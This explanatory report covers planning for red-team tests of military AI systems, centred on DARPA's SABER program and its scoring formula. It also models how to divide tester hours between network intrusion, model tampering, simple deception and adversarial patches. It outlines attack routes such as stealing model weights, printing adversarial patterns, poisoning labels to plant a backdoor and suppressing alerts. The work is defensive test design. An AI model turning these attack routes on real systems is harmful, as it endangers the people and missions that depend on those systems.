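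DARPA's SABER program is based on the hypothesis that a red team with the latest techniques can assess AI-enabled battlefield systems more effectively than one without them. The techniques are physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare (PACE). Electronic warfare uses radio and other emitted energy to jam or mislead sensors. The team combines these techniques in what DARPA calls an AI kill chain, a series of steps that ends with the AI making an error or failing. For example, testers might break into a database, copy the model, use it to compute a pattern that fools it, and print the pattern on material that doesn't reflect glare.

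Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that work on these risks had been "overly focused on the model". His slides mark eight points of attack, only some of which involve the model directly. An attacker might stage scenes that end up in the training data, tamper with a sensor, or corrupt the feed between the sensor and the database. Bastian's view falls between the practitioners' slogan and the academic literature because it treats intrusion as one of several ways to attack the AI.

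### What counts as an attack

DARPA lets testers attack by any route, but the attack has to affect the AI itself. For example, testers may break into a self-driving vehicle's computer to copy the model's weights, or change the weights so that the vehicle steers badly, but they may not take over the steering directly. They also may not attack the owners' command posts, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

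The rule makes sense for a program about AI, because a team free to take over the steering would probably do so and learn nothing about the model. But it means SABER can't determine which threat is greater, since a real intruder who reached the steering would have no reason to attack the model's weights. The program can still show which route to the model works best, for instance whether testers slow the vehicle more by breaking in or by putting up an adversarial patch.

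The table sets SABER beside the rules and advice described above.

| Source | Force | Intrusion testing | Attacks on the model | Split of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, AI test manual | Binding, except for generative AI and some other types | Required, through the survivability manual | Required | None fixed |
| Department of Defense, AI cybersecurity guide | Mostly advice | Scans, and authorization of the hosting system | An assessment of each model, and realistic tests | None fixed |
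| National Academies | Advice | Yes | Yes, as an extension of cyber tests | Cyber defense comes first |
| DARPA, SABER | Research program | Only as a route to the AI | Yes | Left to the red team |

### A ground vehicle and a drone

The program has two nine-month exercises. In each, the red team attacks one kind of system in four experiments, each lasting about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The systems already exist, and the armed forces could field them within one to three years.

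| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar and radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal imaging |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In any direction |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions that succeed |

Testers can guess where the ground vehicle will drive and put something in its way, but they may have to fool several sensors at once. The drone has fewer sensors, but it can approach from any side, and patches in earlier trials lost much of their effect when the angle changed. Because speed is one of the measures, testers can also try simple deception and see whether a cardboard box in the road slows the vehicle as much as a computed pattern does.

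How much the testers know about their target will vary. Under the solicitation, they get no passwords, backdoors already installed on sensors, or copies of the model's weights in advance. But less than three weeks later, DARPA described more help in its answers to bidders. The red team will get general information about each system and possibly a substitute to practice on, and the experiments will include white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Hidden-box presumably means that testers can't even query the model. The two documents are compatible if the testers start some runs with nothing and others with more.

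That variation may be the most useful part of the design. The comparison in the previous section depended on how much a stolen model improves a patch. If SABER's testers attack the same vehicle with and without the weights, they can measure the difference, and a planner could then judge how much protecting the weights is worth.

The results of poisoning tests will be harder to interpret. DARPA told bidders that it would test poisoned pipelines but couldn't guarantee that the system's owners would retrain on data the red team had corrupted. This is realistic, because an enemy has no such guarantee either. But if the vehicle drives normally afterwards, the testers need to find out whether the model was trained on the bad data without being affected or was never trained on it.

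The design also has a weakness as a test of its hypothesis. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, and its results become the baseline. The team then returns three times with new tools. By month nine, it will have spent three earlier weeks with the vehicle, so it might do better even with the old tools. Sending a second, equally experienced team with the old tools in month nine would separate the two effects but add to the cost.

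DARPA expected to make several awards for attack techniques and one for combining them into a toolkit. Proposals were due May 6, 2025, and the program runs for 24 months, so on that schedule it can't finish before May 2027.

### A score that can reward doing nothing

DARPA judges the red team by a formula that includes time and money:

score = 1/(a·P + b·T + c·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle slowed to 80% of its usual speed has a P of 0.8. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c add to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters. A higher score is better, and the goal for the last experiment is a score 40% above the baseline.

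Suppose a is 0.5 and the other two weights are 0.25 each. The table shows an invented baseline, two ways to reach the goal, and one more case.

| Result | P | T | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| Same harm, far quicker and cheaper | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 2.07 |
| Far more harm, same time and cost | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.08 |
| No attack at all | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

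A team could reach the goal without slowing the vehicle any further. Worse, a team that did nothing would easily beat the baseline and come close to the goal. An attack scores better than doing nothing only if a·(1 − P) is greater than b·T + c·C, so one that does slight harm at moderate cost scores worse.

This needn't be a problem for SABER, because DARPA will scale time and cost using the baseline results and can change the weights to suit each exercise. For example, with weight a at 0.8 and the other weights at 0.1, the baseline scores 1.33 and doing nothing scores 1.25. DARPA also describes the formula as a way to explore trade-offs rather than pick a single winner. But a planner who reuses the formula should report the harm separately and set a minimum for it.

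The formula also doesn't account for whether the owners notice an attack. Two attacks that slow the vehicle equally would get the same score even if one looked like the effect of a muddy lens and the other set off an alarm. DARPA does plan to experiment with how easy the attacks are to detect, which matters a great deal for a tool whose misses look like ordinary errors.

### Who could carry out these tests

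Bastian described gaps in tools, methods, places and people. The department had no proving ground where a red team could combine physical, digital and cyber attacks on AI. Certified cyber teams are scarce, but planners who get one at least know what standard it has met. In March 2025 they had no such assurance about AI red teams, because no Pentagon organization had proper guidelines for certifying them.

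Test space remains a concern for ordinary weapons too. In its fiscal year 2025 report, DOT&E called for more open-air range space and for ranges that imitate the enemy's current and future capabilities. A trial that flies a drone over painted trucks needs that kind of space, while a network team can do much of its work from a desk.

Security clearances further limit the supply of people. Anyone who takes part in a SABER exercise needs at least a Secret clearance, and each lead bidder needed three managers who already had one. Much of the research on computed attacks comes from universities, where many researchers are not American citizens. DARPA allows some of them to contribute to unclassified work between exercises, but they can't come to the range to see why a patch failed.

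The pace is also slow. SABER's red team will assess two systems in 18 months of exercises. At that rate, one team would need 15 years to assess 20 systems. Later teams should be faster, because a research program has to invent its methods as it goes. DARPA hopes to produce a toolkit in which an AI agent recommends attacks for each system. This would save testers some of the work of choosing attacks, but they would still have to print the patch and travel to the range.

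The shortage of cyber testers may also get worse, because Jamison reports that the 2026 manual increases the need for qualified people, tools and money. DOT&E is a SABER partner, along with US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, so it is a natural candidate to take over the program's methods. However, it would have fewer staff to do so after the 2025 cuts.

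## Dividing the red team's hours

Pentagon rules require a program to test both the network and the model but don't specify how to divide the effort, and certified testers and range days are scarce. A planner with a few hundred hours must decide who will do the testing and what they will work on. The choice of testers limits how the hours can be divided, because two teams with separate contracts can't easily swap hours halfway through a test.

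### Three ways to organize the testers

The simplest arrangement is to send in network testers first and give model specialists the remaining time. According to a briefing from the defense trade association NDIA (2021), programs had come to treat permission to operate as the goal of cyber testing and relied heavily on vulnerability scans. Red teams then showed in operational tests that the approved systems were vulnerable, typically to low-level tactics. If basic methods still work on approved systems, network testers will probably find something serious early on. Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing about commercial AI, add that most language models take little effort to break, so real adversaries don't need elaborate attacks. Neither argument applies well to a drone that takes no prompts and has no network link in flight.

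Others want a separate team for AI, a view that *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes and rejects. Its supporters say that software and AI differ in kind, so each team should focus on the problems specific to its field. They also fear that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest path, whatever it is called, and that secure components can still form an insecure system.

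Some of their other points, however, support a separate team. Over a decade of research has made little progress against adversarial examples. AI failures may appear only in rare situations and may be impossible to explain afterward. Few network testers have practice looking for such failures.

A planner who hires an "AI red team" for an image model may also get the wrong people. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* criticizes a common definition centered on prompts for implicitly excluding every system that isn't a language model. The drone-video tool takes no prompts, so a team of prompt writers would have little to test.

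Sinha and colleagues regard AI red-teaming as a specialized branch of cyber red-teaming and want joint teams, formed by adding AI experts to cyber teams or cyber experts to AI teams. They base this on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning a system, analyzing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software.

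The contrast is striking, but it comes from counting papers, not tests. Many of the cyber papers probably covered systems without AI. Microsoft's AI red team also shows that one group can do both kinds of work. In the outdated video decoder case, its testers scanned the services behind the product before sending in the malicious file.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also favor mixed teams. They divide the work into two levels, the whole system over its lifetime and the model inside it. They want testers to use what they learn about the system to set priorities for testing the model, and to reassess the system when they find a flaw in the model.

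Majumdar and colleagues concede that cybersecurity's methods may not transfer, partly because AI behaves probabilistically. This affects how many hours a test needs. A network tester can prove that a stolen password works by logging in once, but a tester whose pattern hides a truck from the AI on one pass may have been lucky and needs more passes to find out.

None of these positions is based on a trial in which separate and joint teams tested the same system. SABER's mixed team won't provide that comparison, because no separate teams will work alongside it. The better argument for a joint team is that it has one budget. Even if its network specialists never learn to compute an adversarial patch, a lead who controls all the money can end the network work early and pay for two more days of flying.

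Separate Pentagon manuals make it harder to divide the red team's hours. DOT&E wrote the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI, while the research and engineering office wrote the Department of War's manual on cyber developmental testing. A planner who wants one test plan will have to combine the two herself.

### From the mission failure back to the entry points

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start from the harm an attack could do and work backward to the ways an adversary could cause it. For the drone-video tool, the planner might define mission failure as a column of missile launchers driving down the road without any analyst learning of it within ten minutes. That definition includes both a delayed alert and an alert that an intruder dismisses from a stolen account. An instruction to "test the robustness of the model" would leave out both.

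The wording of a red team's instructions matters more than planners may expect. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods for testing generative AI. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and the time allowed from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then had a language model make 22,500 attacks on five others under 45 sets of instructions.

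Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm very broadly or very specifically than when they fell in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. The attackers were programs writing prompts, so these results aren't a good reason to delete definitions from a brief for human testers. But Feffer and colleagues' broader conclusion, that coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery", probably holds for people too, since testers are unlikely to report a late alert if their brief mentions only missed vehicles.

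After defining the failure, the planner lists every place where it could begin and who could reach that place. She can then cross out attacks that can't work. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions hidden in base64, a way of encoding text. A small model may not understand base64, in which case testing it with such instructions would waste time. Painting a truck to deceive a tool that uses only radar would also waste time.

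Intrusion stays on the red team's list even when a drone has no link in flight, because the drone still gets its model and updates from a computer on the ground. Sinha and colleagues recommend estimating each target's value to the mission and the likelihood that a specific adversary would exploit it. For example, an army that has captured one of the drones can reach the model on board, which a criminal who has never seen one can't do.

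### Access the testers didn't win

If testers have to break into the network before they can tamper with the model, the break-in may take up the whole test and leave the model untested. Giving them network access lets them test the model without breaking in first.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets detailed rules for red teams that attack the live systems of banks and other financial firms without the defenders' knowledge. Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks, but real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the law. Testers who run short of time or can't get past the defenses can therefore receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, and continue toward the next target. The few people at the firm who know about the test and a test manager from the supervising authority must both approve the leg-up.

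The test plan lists the help, or "leg-ups", that testers may need and sets deadlines for providing it. This is sensible because testers who think they are close to getting in often want another week. Deadlines matter even more in a small military test, because 600 hours spread over 12 weeks is 50 hours a week, little more than one full-time tester.

*TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023), from Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, explains how much help to give a red team. This help, called a leg-up, compensates for the testers' ethical limits and their limited time and resources. The bank prefers that testers get information before access, because information helps them less. The table adapts the guidance's three kinds of help to the drone-video tool.

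| Kind of help | Example from banking | Equivalent for the drone-video tool |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Which computers are worth attacking | Where the program stores its labels and model files |
| Access | An ordinary employee's account | A labeler's account at the contractor |
| Assistance | Someone inside plugs in a device | A technician connects a device to the ground station |

Norges Bank forbids a bank being tested from helping the testers by switching off security controls or handing over the final target, since either would spoil the result. For the drone-video tool, the program likewise shouldn't disable the checksum comparison or let the testers replace the installed model directly, because the test would then show only that a bad model gives bad answers.

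Whether an insider should help the testers also depends on why an earlier attempt failed. If phishing emails failed because no employee clicked, an insider may open the next one for the testers, since a real attacker would probably find someone careless eventually. If a security control blocked the malicious file, that help isn't justified, because the test would then disregard a defense that worked.

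Norges Bank warns against granting access through accounts in the testers' own names, because a defender who looks up the names may discover that the testers work in security. It also requires the final reports to document every leg-up, meaning any help the testers were given. Without that record, a commander who reads that the red team altered the model may believe that the team broke in without help. The report should state how far the testers got unaided and, separately, what they did with the access they received.

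Neither bank document covers machine learning, so a program has to extend the method carefully. Giving testers a copy of the model's weights helps them a great deal, and an enemy may never get one. If testers fool the model by using the weights, they should try again without them before anyone treats the result as likely in war.

### What another hour is worth

After these steps the planner has a list of reachable targets, grouped into lines of testing. She still has to assign the hours. A simple formula makes her guesses explicit. If testers spend h hours on a line, its expected value is

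v(1 − e^(−h/k))

Here v is the chance that a serious flaw exists times the harm it would do to the mission, on a scale from 0 to 10, and k is the number of hours testers need for a 63% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. They reach a 50% chance after about 0.69k hours, so a planner can estimate k by asking specialists how many hours they would need for a 50% chance and dividing the answer by 0.69.

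The first hours on a line find the most, and later hours find less and less. One more hour is worth

(v/k)·e^(−h/k)

If an extra hour of intrusion would find more than an extra hour of tampering, the planner should move an hour from tampering to intrusion. The split is best when one more hour would be worth the same on every line that gets any hours. A line gets none if its first hour, worth v/k, is worth less than that.

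The table applies this to 600 hours for a drone-video tool that runs on a network. Every estimate in it is invented.

| Line of testing | Chance × harm = v | k | Value of first hour | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 200 | 0.040 | 304 |
| Model tampering from granted access | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 150 | 0.033 | 200 |
| Simple deception | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 50 | 0.060 | 96 |
| Computed attacks | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 300 | 0.003 | 0 |

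Setting the value of the next hour equal to the common level λ gives h = k·ln(v/(k·λ)), and the planner adjusts λ until the hours add up to 600. Here λ is about 0.00877, so intrusion gets 200 × ln(0.04/0.00877), or about 304 hours.

Simple deception has the third-highest v, but its first hour is the most valuable because the work goes quickly. A planner with just 20 hours should spend all of them on it. With 600 hours, a team can expect to find 12.5 of a possible 17 points of harm using the best split, 10.6 by dividing the hours equally among the four lines, and 7.6 by spending them all on intrusion.

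Computed attacks enter the plan only when the total passes about 987 hours. By then, another hour on any of the other lines is worth no more than 0.0033. Below that total, computed attacks get zero hours because, on these guesses, the testers would find more harm elsewhere in the same time, not because such attacks are harmless. Their low chance reflects both the effort they take for an enemy who has easier routes and how badly they did in most field trials.

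### A drone with no link in flight

Now suppose the program fields an attack drone that carries its model on board and has no radio link in flight. An intruder can reach it only through the computer that loads its software. Nobody watches the video, so nobody can correct the drone when its model is fooled. The enemy can also capture a drone and study its model. The 50% chance given for computed attacks mostly reflects how little is known about them.

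| Line of testing | Chance × harm = v | k | Value of first hour | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 200 | 0.010 | 62 |
| Model tampering from granted access | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 150 | 0.020 | 151 |
| Simple deception | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 50 | 0.120 | 140 |
| Computed attacks | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 300 | 0.017 | 247 |

Computed attacks go from no hours to the largest share, though simple deception still has the higher v. The reason is again how quickly testers find weaknesses. After 140 hours on simple deception, they have a 94% chance of finding any serious weakness to it, so more time there would add little. After 247 hours on computed attacks, the chance is only 56%.

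A red team that divided its hours for the drone as it did for the networked tool would find 8.9 points of harm instead of 10.9. It would learn nothing about computed attacks and would spend half its time on a network that the drone disconnects from at takeoff.

### How much one guess matters

These numbers are based on guesses and are less precise than they look, so the planner should vary one at a time and see how the result changes. For example, lowering the chance of a successful computed attack on the drone from 50% to 20% lowers v from 5 to 2.

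| Line of testing | Hours if v = 5 for computed attacks | Hours if v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 62 | 141 |
| Model tampering from granted access | 151 | 210 |
| Simple deception | 140 | 159 |
| Computed attacks | 247 | 90 |

Below a v of about 1.2, computed attacks would get no hours. The split is therefore sensitive to the guess at v, but the amount of harm found is much less so. If the true value is 2 and she keeps the plan she made for 5, she still finds about 96% of the harm she would have found with the best plan. The loss is small because the extra hours on computed attacks still find some harm, and the hours taken from the other lines were their least productive.

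The networked tool behaves the same way. If v for computed attacks is 5 instead of 1, the best plan gives them 110 hours, but a plan that gives them none loses only about 3% of the expected findings. So it is rarely worth arguing over whether a line should get 90 hours or 110.

Spending no hours on a line is more dangerous than these small losses suggest, because the team can't discover that its guess was wrong. Next year's planner will see that nobody found a computed attack and may enter the same low number again. In the first example, moving 20 hours to computed attacks reduces the expected findings by less than 1% and gives the program some evidence of its own.

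Better tools can lower k. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a single framework for attacking both language models and image classifiers, which according to its subtitle cuts the work from weeks to hours. If such a framework reduced k for computed attacks from 300 to 100, those attacks would get about 11 hours instead of none in the networked tool's split. In the drone's split, their share would fall from 247 hours to about 203, because the testers would finish sooner. K will probably fall less for outdoor work.

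The 11 hours also show a flaw in the formula, which assumes that testers get results from the first minute. A field trial needs a printed pattern, a truck, a drone and permission to fly before it produces any result. The planner should either allot enough hours for a whole trial or limit this allocation to desk work.

### Moving hours after the first findings

The ECB requires at least weekly meetings during active testing, and the red team can use each one to revise the split. Suppose the network testers start first and break into the networked tool after 100 of their 304 hours. If that was the only serious way in, the formula moves about 148 of the remaining 204 hours to tampering, 49 to simple deception and 6 to computed attacks. Most networks have more than one way in, so a careful planner would keep some of those hours on network testing.

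Failure has a less obvious effect. Suppose the testers work for 200 hours without getting in. The chance that a serious way in exists falls from 80% to

(0.8 × e⁻¹)/(0.2 + 0.8 × e⁻¹) ≈ 60%

If the other lines of work haven't started, the formula now gives intrusion another 174 hours, up from the 104 left in the original plan. The original plan gave it fewer because the testers might have found the way in by this point, making further hours useless. The planner now knows they haven't. A manager who takes 200 fruitless hours as proof that the network is secure will stop too soon. Meanwhile, the tampering work can go ahead because its testers already have access.

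The planner should also reserve time to test the repairs, because otherwise the program won't know whether they fixed the flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and warn that a repair may introduce new risks. Holding back 60 of the 600 hours assigned to the networked tool reduces the first round's expected findings by less than 5%.

### How a bad split shows

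Network testers often aim for administrator access, which gives them complete control of a computer. If they stop there, their report will list captured accounts and machines but no alerts that failed to reach an analyst. The program's staff will then know what to patch, but not whether an intruder could hide a truck from analysts.

The cause may be a lack of time or a badly chosen goal. The ECB requires test plans to schedule separate time for getting in, moving through the systems and carrying out the final action. The same schedule would help here, as long as the final action is to cause the mission failure. The network team for the drone-video tool should finish by delaying or suppressing an alert on a test copy, with an analyst at the screen.

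Model testers can make the opposite mistake. They might report that a pattern hides 95% of vehicles when they have only pasted it into image files. They give no altitude, no camera and no result for a plain sheet of the same size. Patterns that worked digitally have so often failed outdoors that such a figure is weak evidence that the pattern would hide vehicles from the drone.

This usually happens because testers can use computers every day but the range only on some days. They keep improving the digital attack while they wait for a flying day, and by the time one comes they have used up their hours. They can prevent this by booking the range before the work starts, or by flying an early, imperfect pattern, which may show in an afternoon that the camera can't resolve it.

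The hardest attacks to notice are those that combine findings from two competent teams. Suppose the network testers find that a contractor's account can edit a folder of labels, but rate this as minor because the folder contains no secrets. The model testers show that 200 false labels would create a backdoor, but rate the attack as unlikely because they assume no outsider can edit the labels. Each report is reasonable on its own, but an attacker who took over the contractor's account could add the false labels and hide a truck from the model.

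This gap shows when the two teams write reports without using each other's findings. For example, the network team might copy the model file while the model team tests weights that the developer supplied. Nobody would then know whether the stolen file was complete and current, or whether anyone could run it. Microsoft's testers avoided this problem in the operation that extracted private data by using the results of each step in the next.

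Majumdar and colleagues' two-way exchange of findings addresses this only if someone has time for it. The planner can make the handover a separate line in the formula. If she gives it a v of 4 and a k of 100 in the networked example, it gets about 121 of the 600 hours, half of them taken from intrusion testing. In that time, the network testers pass on exactly what they stole or gained permission to change, and the model testers must build their attack using only that.
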